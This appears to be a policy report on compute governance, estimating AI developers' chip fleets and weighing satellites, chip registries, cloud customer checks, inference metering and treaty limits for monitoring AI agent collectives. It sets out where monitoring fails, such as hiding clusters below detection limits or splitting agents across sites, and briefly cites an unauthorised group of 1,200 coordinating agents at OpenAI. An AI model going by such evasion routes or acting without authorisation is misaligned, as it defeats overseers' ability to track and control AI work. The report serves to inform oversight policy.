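| Anthropic | 1.190 million | 0.842–1.717 million | a rival's memo, spending, known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 million | 0.606–1.638 million | Meta's total, less other uses |
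| SpaceXAI | 0.615 million | 0.551–0.700 million | two well-studied sites |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.743 million H100e. Compute grew 17-fold while power grew only about tenfold, because the power needed per H100e fell from 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1. The total leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add about 25 percent.

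Estimates of Anthropic's compute conflict. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, while press reports put its 2025 cloud spending at just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Scaling OpenAI's chip count by relative power capacity gives about 1.3 million H100e for Anthropic, while scaling it by relative spending gives about 700,000. Anthropic may have added much of its compute late in the year, which would explain part of the gap.

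The difficulty with Google and Meta is working out how many of their chips go to their AI laboratories rather than to other uses, which satellite images cannot show. Google owned about 5 million H100e and says that roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta also uses its chips to select the posts and advertisements that its users see.

### The compute outside the leading developers

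The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 to 51 percent of the 12 to 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were probably not yet installed.

Monitoring only these developers misses 6 to 10 million H100e, or three to six times OpenAI's fleet. Most of these chips probably do ordinary work, such as recommending videos or running open-weight models. But their owners can switch many of them to running language-model agents, and just 1 percent of the total would be 60,000 to 100,000 H100e.

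The leading developers' share of AI compute may grow. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their share reaches about 80 percent within five years, so monitoring two companies would cover most of the world's AI compute. But after five years of tripling, the remaining 20 percent would be almost 50 times today's entire stock. Epoch AI doubts that growth could continue at this pace without a dramatic change in the economy.

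### What is visible at each size

How easily someone can hide a group of chips depends on its size. The next table uses 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, OpenAI's average at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt. The last three columns are judgements about whether each kind of evidence would plausibly reveal the chips.

| H100e | Power | Hardware cost | Satellite images | Grid connection | Sales records |
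|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 kW | $0.2 million | no | no | only with a registry of every chip |
| 150 | 165 kW | $4 million | no | no | only with a registry of every chip |
| 3,500 | 3.9 MW | $100 million | probably not | not unusual enough | probably |
| 100,000 | 110 MW | $2.9 billion | yes, unless the owner hides the site | yes, unless it makes its own power | yes, unless bought in small lots |
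| 1.7 million | 1.9 GW | $49 billion | yes, site by site | yes | yes |

The 3,500 chips in the middle row are roughly what Anthropic's 30,000 research agents need, and they could fit in a small building. The main buildings of Colossus 1, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, cover 0.07 square kilometres, according to satellite measurements by Epoch AI, and hold about 300,000 H100e. At that density, 3,500 would fit in about 800 square metres, the size of a modest supermarket.

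*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centers look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. Because the limit is in megawatts, more compute can be hidden below it as chips deliver more compute per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 9,000 H100e at OpenAI's average compute per megawatt in 2025, but about 23,000 at the ratio projected for Omaha in 2028.

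Investigators would have fairly few sites above the limit to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one. A government could try to hide a larger site by building it underground and powering it off the grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s. But building such a site would still involve many workers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

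The number of unaccounted-for chips sets another limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These totals match Epoch AI's figures in H100e, so they are probably not counts of physical chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. That would be enough for a secret cluster of 100,000 or more, although somebody would have to collect them in one place without attracting attention.

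### Chips that went missing

Smuggled chips can disappear from the records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and reaches almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of this total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went.

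To estimate the total, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling becomes public, and it uses a range of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent. If every allegation were accurate, a share of 80 percent would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100e, and a share of 10 percent would imply about 2.8 million. Epoch AI then lowers the estimate because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and arrives at a median of 530,000.

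Epoch AI also estimates the total from the buyers' side by multiplying the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that these claims are probably unreliable. Combining its two approaches, Epoch AI estimates 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the time.

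Customs records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

The makers of these chips recorded them as sold, and the records went wrong only when the chips later changed hands. The evidence doesn't show that anyone assembled them into one enormous secret cluster. One seller described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. A $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia inspected the site, yet it still appears in Epoch AI's table of alleged smuggling. Smuggling is therefore better evidence for many hidden groups of a few hundred or a few thousand chips than for one group of 100,000.

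### Location checks and registries

A registry follows each chip individually, so it could cover groups that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips from the factory doesn't stop working at a particular cluster size, whereas searching for hidden clusters does. Tracking is easier because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. But the registry would have to start with millions of chips already in use, some with unknown owners.

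Keeping it accurate requires some way to check where chips are. One method is for a trusted server at a known place to send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within a distance of

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}\ \text{kilometres}$$

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow. The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another device could answer in its place. The test can narrow the chip's location to a region but not to a building, so it can't show whether eight or 100,000 other chips are installed alongside it.

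The US Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind for exported chips. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts timed replies, periodic audits, or certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) examines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive.

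The Act is close to becoming law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. On November 30, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*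 reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. Use on that scale makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that tracking would work against a smuggler who tampers with the chips.

A separate Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with headquarters in China or certain other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. That many chips would draw less than a megawatt,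 which is far too little for satellites to find, so enforcement has to rely on records of who rents the chips. The limit also applies across linked data centers, so customers can't avoid it by dividing a cluster among several sites.

The rule also creates a small part of a registry. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Malaysia plans its own disclosures of chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

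None of this provides a worldwide registry of chips. The Chip Security Act covers chips abroad, so it wouldn't track those in American data centers, where the largest known fleets are. American export law also wouldn't produce a list of the chips Huawei makes and installs in China.

### The same chips with a different user

Even a complete registry would show how much computing capacity exists, not who is using it. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. About 300,000 H100e changed users without any chips being moved. This deal became public, but Epoch AI says that such arrangements are often secret. It marks even the user of Google's Omaha site as "speculative".

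A change in how one company uses its chips is even harder to detect, because it requires no contract. For example, the Commerce Department's rule exempts chips that run commercial recommendation systems, but counting those chips can't show whether they still run those systems.

The estimates are also too coarse to reveal small changes by subtraction. Even if an observer knew exactly how many chips a developer needed for its customers and its declared research, the uncertainty in the developer's total would hide a small unexplained remainder. SpaceXAI's 90 percent interval is the narrowest of the five, and it still spans 149,000 H100e, more than 40 times what Anthropic's 30,000 research agents need at the median estimate.

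## Cloud customer checks and records of inference

A company that rents out chips knows who pays for them, whether that's a developer like OpenAI or someone who wants a single server for an hour. Satellite images can't show who the customers are, so some researchers want governments to use cloud companies the way they use banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious ones.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such know-your-customer (KYC) rules for the United States. The government would set a compute threshold, and adjust it over time, so that the rules covered developers of the most advanced models and few others. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials would need the expertise to run the scheme, and other countries would need similar rules, because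 customers could otherwise rent chips abroad. Cloud access is also easier to take back than an exported chip, because the cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

Heim and other colleagues extended the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives cloud companies four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record-keepers, they store information that officials may need later. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and what they are doing, and as enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Verification is the hardest of these roles when the goal is to detect a superhuman system. The company has to confirm a customer's identity, work out what kind of computation the customer is running, and add up how much compute the customer has used.

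### What became of the rules

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules based on one executive order from Donald Trump's first term and another from Joe Biden. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify every foreign customer's identity before opening an account. They would have recorded the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The rule would have applied to accounts of any size, including a foreigner renting one server.

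The rule would have had other gaps. Its other requirements would no longer have applied once a cloud company had verified that a customer and its owners were American. A separate duty to report work on large AI models covered only training. The rule also defined a cloud service as one on which customers can run software of their own choosing, which probably excludes buying a model's answers from OpenAI. If so, a foreign customer could have bought a million workdays of output without any check under the rule.

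The proposal never became binding. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them. It added that the companies probably know something about their largest customers, but only informally.

Congress has focused on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, regulate remote use of a chip as well as its export. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported in mid-November that the Senate had not yet passed it.

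According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), leaving such rentals alone lets Washington see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps the business with American companies, and gives the government the option of cutting off access later. If CNAS is right, though, the government learns little this way, because cloud companies don't have to pass on what they know.

BIS issued an export rule in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate. The rule requires a licence when a foreign data center provides more than about 750 H100s to a Chinese company, and it makes chip sellers responsible for much of the checking. Sellers have to obtain and keep records of the data center's own know-your-customer checks, according to National Law Review. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a seller is treated as knowing about a violation if the data center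 can't or won't provide enough information. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, and it applies even when a data center takes on a restricted customer long after buying its chips. Data centers that already had such customers have until about February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

Legal training-compute thresholds don't depend on how many instances of a model run, but this limit covers the chips a customer can use for either training or inference, with an exception for commercial recommendation systems. At the median estimate of 15 digital workers per H100e, 750 H100s could do the work of about 11,000 people. Nvidia's own restriction is much looser for large sites. NDTV Profit reports that the company will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, so a data center with 100,000 GPUs could still rent 50,000 to them.

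The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and that it had urged Congress to pass the Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. BIS now says its rules have barred these rentals since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. Even if the rule stands, its purpose is to find links to China and other restricted countries. Sellers and data centers may have to check whether an American or European customer's owners or clients have such links. If they find none, the limit of about 750 chips doesn't apply, whatever the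 customer uses the chips for.

### Telling training from inference

A cloud company's billing records show who rented how many chips and for how long. The company can also measure how much electricity its servers draw and how much data they send to one another and to the internet, without reading the data itself.

A large training run is fairly easy to recognise from this. The hypothetical model in the first section has 400 billion parameters and trains on 1,000 chips at about 3.3 million tokens per second. Suppose the developer runs 15 copies of the model on 64 chips each, and the copies pool what they have learned after every 16 million tokens, or about every five seconds. Each copy then has to send at least one two-byte number per parameter, or 800 gigabytes, every five seconds. Spread across the copy's 64 chips, that is at least about 20 gigabytes per second for every eight chips.

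Eight chips running a hundred instances of the finished model generate about 4,400 tokens per second. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is 18 kilobytes of text per second, about a millionth of the traffic in training. Power use also differs, because the chips in a training run work in step and their power use rises and falls together, while a chatbot's power use varies with customer demand through the day.

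| What the provider measures | Large training run | Chatbot for the public | Agents on a private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | thousands of chips for weeks or months | grows with the number of customers | any size and length |
| Data between servers | heavy and regular | usually light | usually light |
| Data to and from the internet | little after the start | many small requests | depends on the agents' tools |
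| Power | rises and falls in step | follows the time of day | may be steady day and night |

These signs are less reliable for newer methods. Much of a reinforcement learning run is inference, because the model makes many attempts between updates to its weights. A developer may also run a model for weeks to write training data for the next one. Some services spread a model's experts over many servers, which then exchange a lot of data during ordinary inference.

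A provider can therefore spot a conventional large training run with some confidence if the customer isn't trying to disguise it, but it can't do much to distinguish one kind of inference from another. The last column of the table would look the same for agents that check insurance claims as for agents that design a better AI model.

### Why inference is harder to follow

A training run is one job for one customer, so a cloud company can ask about it before signing the contract. Ansari notes that know-your-customer (KYC) checks for training deal with large, identifiable customers, while checks for inference have to deal with huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. ChatGPT alone handles billions of messages a day.

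Several companies may also stand between the chip and the person using it. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceXAI and sells access to its models to software companies, which sell products to their own users. Each company knows its direct customer but not necessarily the customers after that. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that under the November rule, suppliers may have to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information. According to Katten, the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies.

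A user can also buy compute from several providers, each of which sees only its own share. Training is harder to split between providers because the chips need fast connections, but separate instances of a model need little contact with each other. Someone would have to combine the providers' records to learn the user's total, and no American rule requires providers to share them for this purpose.

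Privacy is also a more serious obstacle for inference than for training. An inspector learns about one company's project from a training run, but sees medical questions, legal documents and private messages when reading inference requests. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy problems of compute governance, and considers these problems worse for inference. Counting requests is less intrusive than reading them, but it reveals less about what the model is doing.

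### Twenty mechanisms and their ratings

In a paper published in September 2026, Ansari tries to list what governments could do about inference anyway. The paper divides twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. The top rating, "currently deployable", means a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. The next means the technology exists but needs two to three more years of work. The lower ratings are for mechanisms that need five to ten years of research and for ideas that nobody has built.

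Fifteen of the twenty have commercial foundations, but the rating covers only whether the technology is available, not whether it is ready for a regulator to use. A token counter that a company built for billing could earn the top rating even if no outsider could check its numbers.

Ansari made the ratings alone, from the research literature and the documentation of four vendors, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. A second person then rated seven of the mechanisms, which Ansari had picked at random. They agreed exactly on five, and on the other two the second rater was one step more cautious. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa,

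$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Here $p_o$ is 5/7, or 71 percent, and Ansari reports a kappa of 0.53, which implies that chance alone would give about 39 percent. A version that gives partial credit for near misses comes to 0.74, the figure in the abstract. With only seven cases, one more disagreement would have lowered the simple kappa to about 0.3. Ansari acknowledges that the sample is small. The check is mildly reassuring about the method, but for thirteen of the mechanisms readers have only one person's judgement.

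The most useful part of the paper for a monitor is its analysis of opponents. Ansari considers four roles, each with low, medium or high capability: the developer, the deployer that runs the model, the user, and anyone who retrains the model or builds tools around it. The mechanisms are ready for use only where the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None is adequate against a high-capability state that deploys the model itself.

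The deployer keeps the records, so it can usually look up what happened when a user misbehaves. But if the deployer itself misbehaves, officials need evidence that doesn't depend on its honesty. The ratings apply only to models on major commercial services, so they don't cover a downloaded model on a private server.

### Counting tokens and checking the count

Usage metering is the simplest way to measure a collective, because companies that sell model output already count tokens for every account. At Epoch AI's median of 2.7 million tokens per workday, an account that buys a trillion output tokens a month gets the work of about 12,000 people, and at $10 per million tokens it pays $10 million. Each answer's start and finish times can also reveal a speed advantage, since they show how fast an instance writes.

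A company that rents out chips measures use more crudely, because it counts chip-hours. Suppose a customer rents 96 H100s in servers of eight. If each server runs one private instance that writes 100 tokens per second, the chips do the work of about 40 people. If the chips run large batches at the average rate in the digital-worker estimate, they do the work of about 1,400. The bill is the same in both cases, and only a count of tokens would show the difference.

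Attested hardware might help regulators trust such a count. The maker gives each chip a secret key. When the system starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a protected key. A computer elsewhere checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved one. If the approved software includes a token counter, an outsider can have more confidence in the total without reading any text. The H100 already supports a form of attestation, which cloud companies offer to customers who want to protect their data. But attestation covers only the chips that take part, and it's less convincing when a suspect physically controls the hardware and has the resources of a state.

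Inspectors might also want to know which model produced the tokens. They could rerun a random sample of recorded requests on the declared model and check whether the answers match, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. If 1 percent of the recorded answers came from some other model, a sample of 300 requests has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample this size is enough even for a service with billions of requests, which limits how much private text anyone has to read. However, the tester would need a copy of the model's weights, which developers guard closely.

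A sample can't reveal work that nobody recorded. To find it, inspectors would have to do the compute accounting that *Governing Through the Cloud* describes, and compare the records with what the chips could have done. The eight-chip server with a hundred instances can write about 380 million tokens a day. If its records show 250 million, it may have been idle for a third of the day or doing something else. Measurements of power or processor activity could help inspectors tell which.

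### What a provider would notice

A large rented fleet is obvious to the company that provides it. At $2 an hour for each chip, 3,500 H100s cost about $5 million a month, and 100,000 cost $144 million. The provider negotiates the contract, reserves the hardware and knows who pays. It could find out more about the customer before agreeing, but unless a rule requires it to, it has little reason to risk losing the business.

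Fast service usually leaves a record too, because OpenAI sells it as a separate product at a higher price. A customer who rents ordinary GPUs and runs only a few streams on them is harder to recognise. The provider might notice that the GPUs were doing little arithmetic for how many were rented, but a badly written program or a lack of users can look much the same.

Renting one server to run a brilliant model costs about $16 an hour, or $11,500 a month, and the server resembles thousands of others that run chatbots for small companies. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would identify the customer but wouldn't give anyone a reason to investigate the account. If investigators later traced an attack to the server, they could find out who had paid for it, as long as the cloud provider had checked the customer's identity properly and kept the records.

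KYC is least useful for monitoring the largest developers. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own many of the chips they use, so often no outside provider can check them. Anthropic does have an outside provider at Colossus 1, which it rents from SpaceXAI. But its 30,000 research agents would need about 1 percent of the site's capacity at the median estimate, so it could start running them there without renting more chips, and SpaceXAI would have no new contract or customer to check. Anthropic also has a good reason not to let SpaceXAI see what the chips are doing, because the two companies compete.

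## Proposed treaties that limit small clusters

Satellites can't find a private server, and cloud companies have no reason to investigate one. A treaty could address this by making it illegal to keep more than a few AI chips outside an inspected site. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It drafts fifteen articles for an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The team expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, so it wants to halt development, perhaps for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium.

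### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. Two servers of eight H100s in one building are exactly at the limit, so the agreement would not cover them. Adding a third server would bring all three under the agreement. The owner could keep and use the chips, but only at a declared site that inspectors monitor.

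| Activity | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips together | 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of memory | the chips go to a monitored site |
| Training a new model | 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | ban |

MIRI's draft treaty would ban new models above a training compute threshold that is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. The EU and California laws only impose duties on developers whose models exceed their thresholds. The draft would have stopped Mistral Large 4, whose training probably took at least 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

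An international technical body would run the inspections, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Before a monitored training run, inspectors would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. At declared sites they could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's reported work. If inspectors couldn't establish that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

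### Why the limit is so low

The cluster limit is based on how long a small group of chips takes to train a model. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak rate, which gives 16 H100s about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed, the chips take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the reporting limit by accident. Someone trying to cheat would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

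The same arithmetic seems to lie behind the draft's timetable for finding clusters:

| H100e in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Planned date for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |

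The authorities would find each size group of clusters, except the largest, at about the time it could first break the ban. This timetable comes from an appendix and conflicts with the treaty's articles, which give countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. The appendix's timetable is more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. For the smallest clusters, they rely mostly on compulsory reporting, sales records, payments to owners who hand over their chips, sting operations and informants.

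The limit of 16 H100s is also meant to avoid affecting ordinary people. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some academics would have to move their chips.

At the limit, 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs. But Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little under six years, and 16 H100s could then train it in two years. Published estimates of the trend imply that this drop in compute would take between about eighteen months and fifteen years.

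### What sixteen chips can still do

Two servers can run two private copies of Mistral Large 4. At the average output in the digital-worker estimate, they could instead run about 135 agents at ordinary speed, which would do the work of roughly 240 people. If the agents kept very long texts in memory, the number might be only 5 to 29.

The memory limit restricts the largest models. At 4 bits per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes holds about 2.5 trillion parameters, so Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would fit only if it were compressed further, to 3 bits. The limit on computing power is more effective against running models very fast on special hardware. A Cerebras wafer has the ordinary arithmetic capacity of about 12.5 H100s, so a second wafer would exceed the limit, and a trillion-parameter model needs at least twelve wafers.

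Someone could also spread a larger group of agents over several sites. The 1,200 agents that coordinated at OpenAI in July would need about 140 H100e, or nine sites of 16 H100e each. If the agents worked together on one project, the nine sites would arguably count as a single cluster under the draft. But an inspector would have trouble noticing the connection, because all the text that 16 H100e write, at about 4 bytes per token, is about 0.24 megabits per second, a hundred-thousandth of the 25 gigabits per second in the definition.

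Small clusters could also break one of the training bans. The draft limits further training of old models to 10^23 FLOP, because nobody can recall weights that developers have already published. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, long before the two-year deadline for finding small clusters. Smaller changes would be legal without any report. For example, retraining Mistral Large 4 on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the reporting limit.

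Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan is mainly meant to prevent the creation of new models. They write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use. In August 2025, they thought existing models probably couldn't speed up the creation of superintelligence very much.

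That judgement is now harder to defend. In its 2026 review of Anthropic, METR tentatively attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI, mostly in the role of assisting people. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the draft in conference proceedings that July, they still described it as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. If governments wait longer, people could go on running more capable models after the agreement.

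### Whether the other provisions close the gap

The draft treaty would give inspectors far more information about large declared sites than any current law does. They could compare the operator's account of its work with what the chips were doing, and potentially count the agents. But the draft doesn't limit how many instances of an old model a company may run. OpenAI could use all its chips to run agents, as long as the agents weren't doing forbidden research.

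Restricting the connections between chips is one of the simplest ways to police training, but it would hardly affect such a collective. The draft would let the technical body impose these restrictions, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how this might work. Inspectors could replace the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes per second. In the earlier example of a training run, each copy of the model had to send 800 gigabytes every five seconds, which would take more than two hours over the slow cable. A rack of 100 H100e running agents writes only about 180 kilobytes of text per second, which the slow cable could easily carry.

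Slow connections hinder training less when the method needs less communication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that developers might train frontier models on scattered hardware to escape monitoring, and recommends limits on memory as well as computing power. MIRI's draft limits both and bans research on distributed training.

The research ban is the main measure against small clusters. It covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Medical diagnosis and other narrow applications would stay legal. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps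 hundreds are critical.

This plan suits research done by people. The 135 agents on two servers have no employment records, and only their owner needs to know about their work. Anthropic's nine agents found new training methods on a budget that would rent 16 H100s for about 23 days. Such a group could run small experiments without approaching the reporting limit. It would still need more hardware to turn a discovery into a large model, unless the discovery reduced the compute needed for training enough that its existing hardware sufficed.

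Monitoring training runs offers some protection, because inspectors would notice a technique that wasn't on the approved list, and the technical body could test new models for unexpected gains and lower the limits. The draft also promises whistleblowers protection and asylum. This could expose a secret project with many staff, but it is less likely to expose one person with two servers, who has fewer colleagues who could report the work.

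The United States and China could each block short-notice inspections of suspect sites on their own territory. The draft treaty would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the governing council had approved the visit by consensus. The council's first members are these two countries, and the draft doesn't remove a member's vote when the suspect site is its own. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

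### Aguirre's limit on running AI

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes limits on the compute used to train an AI system and on how much compute the system may use each second. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. His essay describes superintelligent systems as hundreds of times faster than people and able to form larger and more effective groups. He wants hard limits on compute because compute is much easier to control than the capabilities of complex software.

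His example of such a regime caps training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and running at 10^20 FLOP per second. To measure the second quantity, Aguirre counts all the computation that contributed to an output. If *C* is that total and *t* is the time of the output, the rate between one output and the next is

$$R = \frac{C_2-C_1}{t_2-t_1}$$

For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. The cap therefore allows a system about 100,000 H100e:

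| System | Chips | Share of Aguirre's running limit |
|---|---|---|
| One private instance of Mistral Large 4 | 8 H100e | 0.008% |
| OpenAI's unauthorised group of 1,200 agents | 140 H100e | 0.14% |
| Anthropic's 30,000 research agents | 3,500 H100e | 3.5% |
| Dean's forecast of 600,000 AI researchers in late 2027 | 900,000 H100e | 900% |

The limit mainly restricts an advantage in numbers, and only a very large one. At the average output used earlier, 100,000 H100e could run about 850,000 agents at ordinary speed. Dean's researchers would need nine times the compute the cap allows because they are both numerous and fast. But the cap wouldn't stop a single instance from running very fast. At 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol already writes about 90 times faster than the rate of human thought that Epoch AI assumed. If it needs about as much compute per token as GPT-5, one instance running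 at that speed uses less than a hundred-thousandth of the permitted computing rate.

A single instance with superhuman quality would pass just as easily, so only the training cap could prevent it. Aguirre's cap is harder to avoid than the EU's threshold because, if a small model learns from a large model's outputs, the large model's training compute counts toward the small model's total. His proposal would also let the international agency lower the limits as algorithms improve.

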